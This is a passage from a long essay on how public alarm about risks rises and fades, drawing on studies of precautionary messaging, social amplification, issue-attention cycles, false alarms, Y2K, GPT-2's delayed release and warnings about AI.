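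Officials can also try to calm people by taking precautions. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested this in a study of 246 people at an Austrian university, with the possible health risks of mobile phone masts as the example. Everyone read that an international commission considered existing radiation limits adequate. Some also read about an extra precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some places.

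People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not, though for one of the three precautions the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups had rated other risks, including BSE, similarly beforehand, so the texts probably caused the difference. This supports the prediction that precautions make people suspect the danger is real. It was also reasonable to predict that precautions would make people trust the authorities more and therefore worry less, but the results did not support this.

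Wiedemann and Schütz then tested a different precaution on 84 people, who read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. They trusted the protection of public health less than people who had not read this, but they did not feel significantly more threatened. Slovic's students had responded well to local control, but they had imagined a board that could close a plant. Consultation gives residents much less power, and a call for it may also suggest that the authorities disagree about the danger.

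Feeling more threatened could be reasonable, since someone who reads that Switzerland has tightened its limits tenfold might suppose that Swiss regulators know of a risk. The texts also called the existing limits adequate and then described efforts to go beyond them. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) suggests that this kind of inconsistency might make people suspicious. British officials had sent a similar mixed message when they banned cattle offal while insisting that beef was safe.

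Later research has mostly confirmed that announcing precautions makes people think a risk is greater. However, *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* describes an experiment in which people became more worried after reading any brochure about electromagnetic fields, even a purely technical one. Drawing attention to a danger may be enough to increase worry. If so, a company that publishes a reassuring statement about an incident its customers have not heard of could make them more anxious than if it had said nothing.

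None of this research measured how well reassurance calms people who are already alarmed. In the 2005 experiments, everyone read that the limits were adequate, so there was no comparison group without that reassurance. The effects were also small, and they were on feelings rather than behavior. Someone who feels slightly more threatened by a phone mast may still do nothing about it, while a slaughterhouse worker who understands why a precaution matters may follow it more carefully.

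### When reassurance is worth giving

Needless alarm can do serious harm. In October 1995, British medical authorities warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have linked the warning to about 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The risk had doubled, but only from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either the older or the newer pills.

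A good statement would have reassured these women by giving them the actual numbers and advising them not to stop taking the pill until they had talked to a doctor. Unlike a claim that the pill was safe, this would have let them know that the danger was real, how large it was and what to do about it.

Officials often don't have such numbers, and they may fear that admitting this will frighten people or reduce their trust. Wiedemann and Schütz found no sign of either effect. In both experiments, some participants read an extra sentence saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether existing protection was sufficient. They felt no more threatened than the other participants, and in the experiment that measured trust, they trusted the authorities about as much. One sentence may have been too weak a test, so this is only modest evidence that officials can admit uncertainty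 without alarming people or losing their trust.

A stronger argument for candour is that a statement that admits uncertainty can stay credible after bad news. In 1990, a minister could have told the public, "We think it unlikely that people can catch BSE from beef, but we don't know, and that is why slaughterhouses must remove every piece of brain and spinal cord." That would have been true at the time and given slaughterhouse workers a reason to be careful. In March 1996, people would still have been frightened, but they would have had less reason to feel deceived.

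Such a statement would have led some people to stop eating beef, and farmers would have lost money because of a danger that might have turned out not to exist. Ministers were entitled to care about this, but they could have compensated farmers for lower sales more easily than they could restore public trust after the reversal.

Candour also works better when people can do something with the information. A pilot who knows what MCAS does can practise responding to it, and an airline that has seen the FAA's estimate can decide to wait for the software fix. After an AI incident, a company's customers might want to know whether to change their passwords or turn off an agent.

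## How public attention rises and fades

Alarm can end without any reassurance. People get used to a danger, other news draws their attention, and those who remember the last disaster move away or die. Alarm may also be out of proportion to the damage. A minor accident sometimes frightens a whole country, while a danger that kills thousands of people every year is hardly noticed.

### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

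The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that people judge an accident partly by what they think it foretells, which he called its signal value. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, including Slovic, 1988) illustrated this with two accidents. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone knows roughly how trains go wrong. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm if people conclude that nobody properly understands or controls the technology and that worse accidents could follow.

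Such alarm can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst is studying a railway that has had 200 serious crashes in 100 years. One more crash in the next year leaves her estimate at about two a year. She also expects a new kind of laboratory to have one accident in 50 years, but has very little evidence for that figure. If an accident happens in the first year, the method used earlier for escaped AI agents nearly doubles her estimate, from 0.020 to 0.039 a year. She learns far more from the laboratory accident than from the crash, even if the accident hurt nobody.

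A statement can have signal value too. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that when regulators describe a contaminant in the water as a very low risk compared with other risks, people may conclude that the regulators don't care about those it will harm. When an official resigns for reasons of conscience, people may conclude that the managers are hiding something. Even a correct reassurance can therefore increase public alarm.

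Few people witness an accident, so most learn about it through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations. These include the scientists who assess the danger, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each selects part of the message, interprets it and passes on a new version. Heavy coverage can raise alarm even when it is balanced. Disputes between experts, dramatic details and symbols such as the mushroom cloud can also raise alarm.

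People then act on their alarm, and their actions have further effects. After bacteria contaminated some Vacherin Mont d'Or, Switzerland ordered 200 tons of the cheese burned. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of Vacherin from all producers fell by more than 25%.

The same channels can dampen concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt, and indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Radon causes no accidents for journalists to report, and a homeowner who asks her neighbours may hear that they have lived there for years without trouble. People need some of this dampening to cope with all the dangers around them, but it can also leave them unprotected.

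The theory describes an alarm afterwards better than it predicts one. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework". They also denied that a "true" risk exists apart from people's experience of it, so it is unclear what people are amplifying. When they call smoking a dampened risk, they seem to be comparing the public's interest with the experts' assessment.

Signal value doesn't explain why alarm fades, either. When researchers repeated a 1978 survey almost 40 years later, Americans ranked risks in nearly the same order, and dread and uncertainty still explained the ranking. If people's sense of a danger can be this stable, they may stop paying attention to it even though they still think it is just as great.

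### Downs's five stages

To explain why attention fades, the American economist Anthony Downs proposed in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that many domestic problems go through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle." In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Then a dramatic event, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, alerts and alarms the public, and people become very enthusiastic about solving the problem.

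In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost. Some may also benefit from what causes the problem, as commuters do from the traffic that pollutes their city. Interest then declines because some people become discouraged, others find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By this time, another problem has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery. In the post-problem stage, the first problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes set up during the period of enthusiasm often survive.

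Simonpoli (2023), in a guide for students at the London School of Economics, writes that attention seldom stays on a problem long enough to produce effective change. But governments can do a lot while it lasts. Political scientists who looked for Downs's cycle in American government found that organisational activity in a policy area usually peaked when public concern did, or immediately afterwards. A new agency can keep working without constant public attention, though it may achieve little.

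Downs's stages can vary in length, and attention can revive during the last one, so almost any rise and fall in attention can be made to fit the theory. ARRC's *The Issue-Attention Cycle* suggests that climate change has been through all five stages. Yet if people became more worried about it next year, a supporter of the theory could call that a revival or the start of a new cycle.

Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit other people, and soon stop being exciting to watch. Taking these limits seriously makes the theory easier to test. The Vietnam War met the conditions poorly because it threatened many young men with conscription and kept producing dramatic pictures. It dominated American news for about ten years. Indoor radon differs in another way, because it did not cause much alarm to begin with.

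Attention does not necessarily fade by itself. Researchers who study waves of news coverage also consider where politicians are debating an issue, how hard interested groups lobby journalists, whether reporters can find a new story to tell, and what else is competing for space. A company that wants people to forget an accident may benefit when the public gets bored, but it can also try to influence the coverage.

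### How fast attention decays

To measure how attention fades, researchers need a recorded activity that people repeat, such as citing a scientific paper or playing a song. Researchers in the United States and Chile used such data to test a model with two speeds of forgetting. At first, people pay attention to a subject because others are talking about it. Some of this talk leads to lasting records, such as reviews and encyclopaedia entries, which people continue to consult after others stop talking about the subject.

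If attention starts at N, the model gives its level after t years as:

S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

Here p is the rate at which attention from conversation dies away, r is the rate at which it passes into records, and q is the rate at which attention to those records fades. Attention from conversation therefore shrinks at the combined rate p + r. The first term in the square brackets soon becomes tiny. The second, which depends on r and q, falls slowly and makes up nearly all the remaining attention.

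The table shows this for an imaginary event that begins with 100 units of attention. In both two-speed columns, p is 0.75 a year and q is 0.05. In the last column, attention keeps falling at the first column's first-year rate.

| Years since the event | Many records (r = 0.10) | Few records (r = 0.03) | One constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 49 | 48 | 49 |
| 2 | 27 | 24 | 24 |
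| 5 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

After a year, the three columns are almost identical, and an observer might say that half the public had lost interest. After ten years, the event with many records gets three times as much attention as the one with few.

The researchers fitted the model to citations of 485,105 physics papers and 1,681,690 patents, and to the online popularity of songs, films and athletes. It generally fitted better than a single constant rate or a log-normal curve. Conversation was the main source of attention to music for about 5.6 years and to athletes' biographies for 20 to 30 years.

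For songs, films and athletes, the researchers compared old and new examples at about the same time instead of following each one over the years, so differences between generations might look like forgetting. Their data also included no accidents or scares, and journalists may stop covering an AI incident within weeks. The model is still a useful reason not to assume that a steep fall in attention will continue to zero.

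The curve can only fall, whereas attention to a danger may jump again when something else goes wrong. Flood insurance is useful for studying this because homeowners have to pay for it and decide each year whether to keep it. The American government sets the price and does not raise it in response to a house flooding. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used 18 years of data on insurance policies and 643 large floods to study how homeowners responded.

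The share of homeowners with insurance in flooded communities peaked at about 9% above what it would otherwise have been, then declined steadily. A town that would have had 200 policies without the flood would have 218 at the peak. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. If another flood hit the same community, the share rose and fell again.

A new flood gave homeowners less information than this response suggests, because most communities had decades of records and detailed flood maps. If a town has flooded in five of the past 50 years, a flood the following year should raise the estimated yearly chance from 10% to about 12%. A resident who has lived there for ten years, seen one flood, and considers only those years would raise her estimate from 10% to 18%.

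Gallagher found that homeowners' behaviour fitted a model in which people give older floods less weight or don't know about them. He could not fully separate forgetting from migration, but the extra insurance bought after a flood disappeared faster in communities with growing populations. Awareness of a flood can therefore fade as people move in and out of a town, even if those who lived through it still remember it.

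Homeowners also bought more flood insurance in unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. Homeowners responded just as strongly when the flooded community had a very different flood history from their own. They evidently noticed the television news, but don't seem to have considered how relevant it was to their own houses.

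Gallagher could reasonably assume that the flood risk stayed about the same throughout. If so, a homeowner who bought insurance after a flood and dropped it five years later wasn't responding to a change in risk. Gallagher thinks that giving old floods too little weight probably leads people to underinsure, and later estimates suggest that more than two-thirds of exposed properties have no flood insurance. However, most homeowners paid premiums 30–40% higher than their expected losses, so someone who could afford to repair her own house might sensibly have gone without insurance.

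### Nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Less than a year later, on 24 September 1963, the US Senate approved a treaty that banned nuclear tests except those underground. *The New York Times* had called the agreement a major step towards easing tension.

The historian Paul Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes how quickly Americans then lost interest in nuclear weapons. He reports that the number of magazine articles about them fell steeply. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did. The missile crisis and the treaty both came between those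 two polls, so they can't show when the decline began.

Some people blamed the apathy on "psychic numbing", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for deadening one's feelings about an unbearable threat. Others blamed the influence of the armed forces and weapons companies. Boyer thinks both played a part but neither fully explains the apathy, since the threat and the companies also existed in the 1950s, when people were protesting.

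His own explanation is that several things changed. The treaties made the danger seem smaller. Nuclear tests disappeared from view once they moved underground, and the government played down civil defence. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy, which gave people a more pleasant way to think about the atom. Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence reassured people that neither side would attack if it was certain to be destroyed in return. Finally, the Vietnam War dominated the news and took up peace activists' time. In 1969, 63% of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's most important problems, while 2% listed the danger of nuclear war.

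The timing suggests that the Vietnam War prolonged the apathy more than it caused it. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said in January 1964 that Americans' acute concern had not lasted. The major American escalation in Vietnam came more than a year later, in February 1965. A few student activists had already turned to Vietnam in the autumn of 1963, but most of the public had not. The treaty and the easing of tension with the Soviet Union more likely started the decline.

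This only partly fits Downs's account. Americans seem to have lost interest because the treaty reassured them that the problem was on its way to being solved, rather than because they discovered how much disarmament would cost.

Some of that reassurance was justified. Fallout from nuclear tests had contaminated wheat and milk, and moving tests underground greatly reduced that danger. But the 1963 treaty did little to slow the arms race, and the physicist Bernard Feld called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". The United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. A 1972 agreement limited the number of missile launchers but did not stop the United States from developing missiles that could each carry up to 16 separately aimed warheads.

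Boyer sees little objective basis for complacency in these years, but he grants that people had some reason to be less afraid, because war seemed less likely. Both judgements could be right. In an invented example (nobody knows the real figures), the yearly chance of nuclear war falls from 2% to 0.5% while the number of people it would kill doubles, so the expected number of deaths falls by half. People who relaxed because the two governments were getting on better may therefore have been right to do so, at least for a while, but those who thought the treaties had shrunk the arsenals were mistaken about a fact they could have checked.

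Americans also seem to have stopped thinking about nuclear war without changing their minds about it. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that people's beliefs had changed very little since 1945. They thought a nuclear war was fairly unlikely but would be horrific. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it, and Fiske found no evidence that they expected their actions to make a difference.

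One belief did change: the share of people who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the 1980s. Fiske notes that researchers ran more surveys when public interest was high, so the evidence is probably weakest for the quiet years. Still, her findings suggest that salience fell much more than concern did after 1963, a gap that also appears in the AI polls of 2026.

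Interest in nuclear weapons revived in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this to radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants, the return of the Cold War, and the end of the Vietnam War, which left peace groups free to work on the issue again. By 1980, American groups were beginning to unite behind a nuclear freeze. President Reagan's arms build-up then helped turn their campaign into perhaps the largest peace movement in American history.

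None of these causes was a near miss on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. Older organisations that had survived the quiet years revived, and new ones joined them. This fits the view that preparation matters more than the size of an incident. The magazine is sympathetic to the activists, as its title makes clear, so it may give them too much of the credit.

### What counts of AI incidents measure

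AI scares are too recent to follow over twenty years, but researchers have begun to study patterns in the news coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes have taken up a growing share of the coverage over time, some have taken up a shrinking share, and others have come and gone.

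A theme can make up a smaller share of coverage without getting less attention. If 20 of 100 stories are about privacy one year and 30 of 300 the next, privacy's share has halved even though journalists wrote more about it. The intermittent themes look the most like reassurance cycles, but incidents that happened in bursts would produce the same pattern without any reassurance.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a count of incidents is also hard to interpret. The count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely someone is to notice and report the harm. Suppose people use an AI system three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report each case. Reported incidents would triple even though each use had become safer.

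Self-driving cars offer a way to check such counts, because companies testing them in California have to report collisions to the state. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports, had 75 incidents involving these cars between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. Abraham and colleagues used statistical methods to divide the period into phases, such as those when incidents were rare or increasing rapidly.

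The phases that Abraham and colleagues inferred from the database bore almost no relation to those in the official reports. The agreement score was 0.062, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Experts who read the same data recognised changes that the statistics had missed. The experts presumably knew which events had affected the industry, so this is better evidence for asking experts than for trusting the counts.

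Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, have no official record to compare with. Abraham and colleagues estimated how widely people used them from the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used Google searches to adjust for public attention. They found a single lasting increase, in March 2022, after which their measure of risk stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. However, people may search more when deepfakes are doing more harm, in which case the adjustment would remove some of the harm they were trying to measure.

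They also describe a case of amplification that began with the database's own blog. A post there stated that deepfake fraud was now a default business model. Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline saying a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale, which presented an informal judgement to readers as research.

A fall in news coverage can also hide a problem that persists. Abraham and colleagues describe an "endemic and unmitigated" phase, in which a harm has become routine and nobody has done much to reduce it. Editors have little reason to keep reporting similar frauds, so coverage may fall while the number of victims stays the same. The number of stories would then drop much as it would if somebody had stopped the fraud.

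## Whether false alarms and repeated warnings reduce the response

The "cry wolf" hypothesis is that each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next warning. The name comes from Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who keeps shouting that there is a wolf when there isn't one, so nobody comes to help when a real wolf appears.

False alarms make people trust the warner less, whereas near misses may leave that trust unchanged but make people think they can survive the danger. If a family boards up its windows for a hurricane and it turns out to sea, they may conclude that forecasters exaggerate. If the hurricane arrives and the house survives, they may decide to stay at home again next time, even though the forecast was right. Better forecasts would help prevent the loss of trust, but they wouldn't change the family's belief that staying is safe.

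The public may mistake a false alarm for a near miss, or the reverse, according to *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on warning systems. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey that asked 804 Americans what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning given without good reason. Some of the second group thought forecasters had lied to them.

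Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked people in the south-eastern United States why they had not protected themselves from a past tornado. In reply, 868 said previous experience had led them to believe they were not in danger, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. The first answer seems closer to the near-miss effect, although the experience might have included false alarms.

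### Alarms in the laboratory

*Cry Wolf* (1984) reports experiments in which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening people with electric shocks. When he cancelled a threatened shock and later repeated the threat, people were less afraid the second time. In one experiment, participants received three warnings over the three minutes leading up to the shock and could protect themselves at any time. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz measured fear and protective behaviour separately because someone who has become less afraid may still take the precaution.

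*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* describes an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. The alarms were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students responded to about the share of alarms they expected to be real.

Responding to alarms only as often as they turn out to be real is usually a mistake. Suppose that a quarter of alarms are real, answering one costs $1 and ignoring a real one costs $10. Someone who answers every alarm loses $1 per alarm. Someone who ignores them all loses $2.50 on average, and someone who answers a random quarter loses about $2.13. If ignoring a real alarm cost only $2, it would be best to ignore them all. A weaker response to an unreliable alarm is therefore complacent only if the danger is serious enough to justify the trouble of responding.

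*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a more realistic experiment, in which students acted as managers of a road-maintenance company. LeClerc (2014) gives the details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. On each of 60 nights, salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised the students when to salt, using a different threshold for each group. Some students also saw the probability of freezing.

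| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

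(The costs are expected values, so they don't depend on each student's luck with the weather.)

Students who received the most false alarms lost $1,084 a night, the same as a control group that received no advice. But raising the computer's threshold from 20% to 30% saved only $16 a night, which was not statistically significant, while telling students the probability saved $59. The higher threshold also made the computer miss more freezing nights. American tornado forecasters face the same trade-off. Since 2012, a smaller share of their warnings have been false alarms, but they have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice of them.

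The experiment may understate the cry-wolf effect, because the share of false alarms varied only from 53% to 68%. Stating a probability also doesn't always help. In an earlier version, salting was worthwhile above a 17% chance of freezing. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. LeClerc found that combining the probability with advice largely solved this problem. Someone warning of an unlikely disaster may therefore need to explain why a small probability is worth acting on.

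### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared regions and found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, after accounting for other differences such as the tornado's strength. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12–29% more deaths. This evidence is indirect because Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter.

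Trainor and colleagues telephoned people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked whether they had protected themselves. People were less likely to have done so in counties where more of the warnings were false. According to the study's statistical model, if 70 out of 100 people acted in a county where half the warnings were false, about 61 would act in a similar county where 70% were false. Not having a family emergency plan made about as much difference as a rise of nearly 40 percentage points in the false alarm rate.

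People in counties with more false alarms were not significantly more likely to think false alarms were common, once the model accounted for other factors. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 out of 10. If false alarms had made people distrust forecasters, one would expect people to have noticed them. Some of the result could also have a simpler explanation, because each county's figure included the year of the event and two of the 17 events were themselves false alarms. Those false alarms would have raised the county's figure and also given people less reason to shelter. With only 17 events, a few unusual ones could have had a large influence, and Trainor and his colleagues themselves urged caution.

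Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in 2016 and found no sign that false alarms in a county made people less likely to act. Imprecision doesn't seem to explain this result. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, in the example above, at least 67 out of 100 people would still act where 70% of warnings were false. The two studies therefore conflict, though both relied on people's own reports of their actions, and respondents to the later survey may have been remembering older storms.

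Respondents estimated that 39% of warnings in their area were false, but the actual figure in their counties averaged about 87%. Those who gave higher estimates were slightly more likely to have protected themselves. This may be because people who take warnings seriously notice more of the false ones. After a false alarm, respondents typically felt relieved and grateful, and no angrier than during the warning. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, though 38% said they would second-guess them.

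In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who had experienced more false tornado alarms thought warnings were less accurate, trusted the National Weather Service less and were less inclined to respond to a hypothetical warning. Tornadoes that struck without a warning also reduced trust, so forecasters can't preserve trust just by issuing fewer warnings.

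People who don't take shelter after a tornado warning may not be ignoring it. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in January 2017. The survivors had followed the danger closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. Trusting the forecast more would not have given them a shelter, though the people who died might have responded to the warnings differently from the survivors.

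These studies suggest that false alarms sometimes weaken the response, but much less reliably than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. Responding to a tornado warning means spending half an hour in a cupboard or basement, and people can often see the storm that prompted it. They may stop responding sooner when a precaution is expensive and the danger is invisible.

### The year-2000 bug

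Many early computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory. When 1999 became 2000, such a program might treat the year as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a valid payment. During the 1990s, programmers searched through old code and either changed years to four digits or made programs treat low numbers such as 00 as years in the new century. Estimates of the worldwide cost usually start at around $300 billion.

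The Y2K bug caused real failures. In 1997, a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. A few days before the new year, thousands of British card machines stopped working because they checked dates several days ahead. The American military briefly could not use information from some spy satellites. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, an error that staff did not discover until May. But there were no widespread power cuts or banking failures, and many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm.

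This conclusion doesn't follow from the good performance of repaired computers, because they would have worked whether or not the repairs were necessary. People often call this problem the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name for a measure that greatly benefits a population but offers little to each person in it.

The computers that nobody repaired are much better evidence. Suppose an unrepaired system had a 20% chance of failing if the danger was great, and a 1% chance if it was small. Ten unrepaired systems would all survive about 11% of the time if the danger was great and 90% of the time if it was small. Finding ten such survivors should therefore multiply the odds that the danger was small rather than great by about eight.

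Countries that did little to prepare for Y2K come close to providing this kind of evidence. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less on preparation than the United States or Britain, and none suffered a disaster. Many small businesses that did nothing were also fine. In a 2005 article, *The Y2K Scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most of the spending had been unproductive or misdirected. For many systems, waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been cheaper. Officials had little reason to recommend this, since they would have been blamed for a failure but not for an unnecessary repair.

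However, countries that spent little still had some protection. Much of their software came from foreign companies that had already corrected it, and some of these countries relied less on old, custom-built programs. Countries that started late could also copy repairs that others had paid to develop. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had worked on the problem, has argued that the repairs prevented serious failures and that people drew the wrong lesson from their success.

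Both sides can be partly right because they are often arguing about different spending. A bank had good reason to repair its main accounting system in advance, since it would have been in serious trouble if it couldn't calculate interest on the first working day of January. A small office with one unreliable spreadsheet could have waited. Nobody has convincingly estimated how much of the $300 billion went on urgent repairs and how much on repairs that could have waited. The experience of the countries that spent little is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, but it does little to show that the original warning was false.

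### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing English. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam, so it released only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release.

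Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others objected that they could not check its results. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model in August. When OpenAI released the original on 5 November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. As companies began to sell much more capable models, the idea that GPT-2 had been too dangerous to release became a standing joke.

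Sceptics conclude that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products, and that people should discount the companies' later warnings. They have better evidence than those who dismiss the year-2000 bug, because OpenAI eventually removed its precaution. It released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 after a nine-month delay, and no wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed. The delay can't explain why the model did so little harm after its release.

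Defenders of the decision reply that OpenAI had warned only of possible harm, and that a short delay let it learn more about the risk with little downside. They also see the delay as practice for withholding a model that really is dangerous. People did use later models in the ways OpenAI had feared. In 2024, the company reported that it had stopped several covert influence campaigns that were using its products, though the campaigns had not reached large audiences.

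That reply is partly right. If ten warnings each concern a harm with a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance that none will occur, even if every warning was accurate. But OpenAI gave no probability in 2019. A company that says only that its model might be misused can hardly be wrong, so the public has no way to tell whether its warnings are accurate. If it stated probabilities, people could at least compare them with what happened.

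It can take a long time to find out which warnings were right. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur used 30 to 50 years of hindsight to examine 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s about technologies such as DDT, fluoridation and birth control pills. He looked for features that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time, such as who first raised the alarm and how biased its main supporters were. By that standard, critics of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 have a fair point about the company's commercial interest in seeming powerful, but the same interest would also have been a reason to release the model at once.

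### Repeated warnings about AI

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction are harder to classify as false alarms than tornado warnings, which cover a particular place for about an hour or less. Most extinction warnings have no deadline, so a year without a catastrophe doesn't make them false alarms. People may still treat them that way if they hear them every few months and nothing happens.

Critics have also worried that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate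 harms, which already concerned them more than catastrophe did.

This is good evidence against a simple trade-off in concern, but much weaker evidence about salience, because participants did not have to choose between the two worries. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the cry-wolf hypothesis, which would have required giving the same people several warnings over months or years.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more pessimistic about the effect of extinction warnings. They found little strong evidence that prominent warnings, including the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, had made the public more interested in regulating AI. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. In polls, the share of people concerned about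 losing control of AI had held steady at around 60%.

They attribute this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and finding it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives, rather than to false alarms. If they are right, the warnings would have had little effect even the first time. Steady concern also fits this explanation better than the cry-wolf hypothesis, under which concern should have fallen as the warnings continued.

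Trippenbach and his colleagues also tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least persuasive of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Because people had to choose between messages, the test ranked them but didn't measure how much action each would prompt, so even the lowest-ranked message might persuade some people to write to their representatives. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which gives them practical experience but also a stake in finding a message that works.

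Search figures usually show interest relative to the busiest period, so one large peak can make earlier interest look negligible. It is also impossible to know how much people would have searched without the warnings. Even so, the timing suggests that reports of deaths did more to interest the public in regulation than years of warnings.

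## When an incident changes policy

Public interest in regulation doesn't guarantee regulation. Governments have too little time and money to deal with most problems, and they never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas, as Signé (2026) notes in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*. An incident can draw politicians' attention to a problem, but their response depends heavily on what was prepared beforehand.

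### Kingdon's three streams

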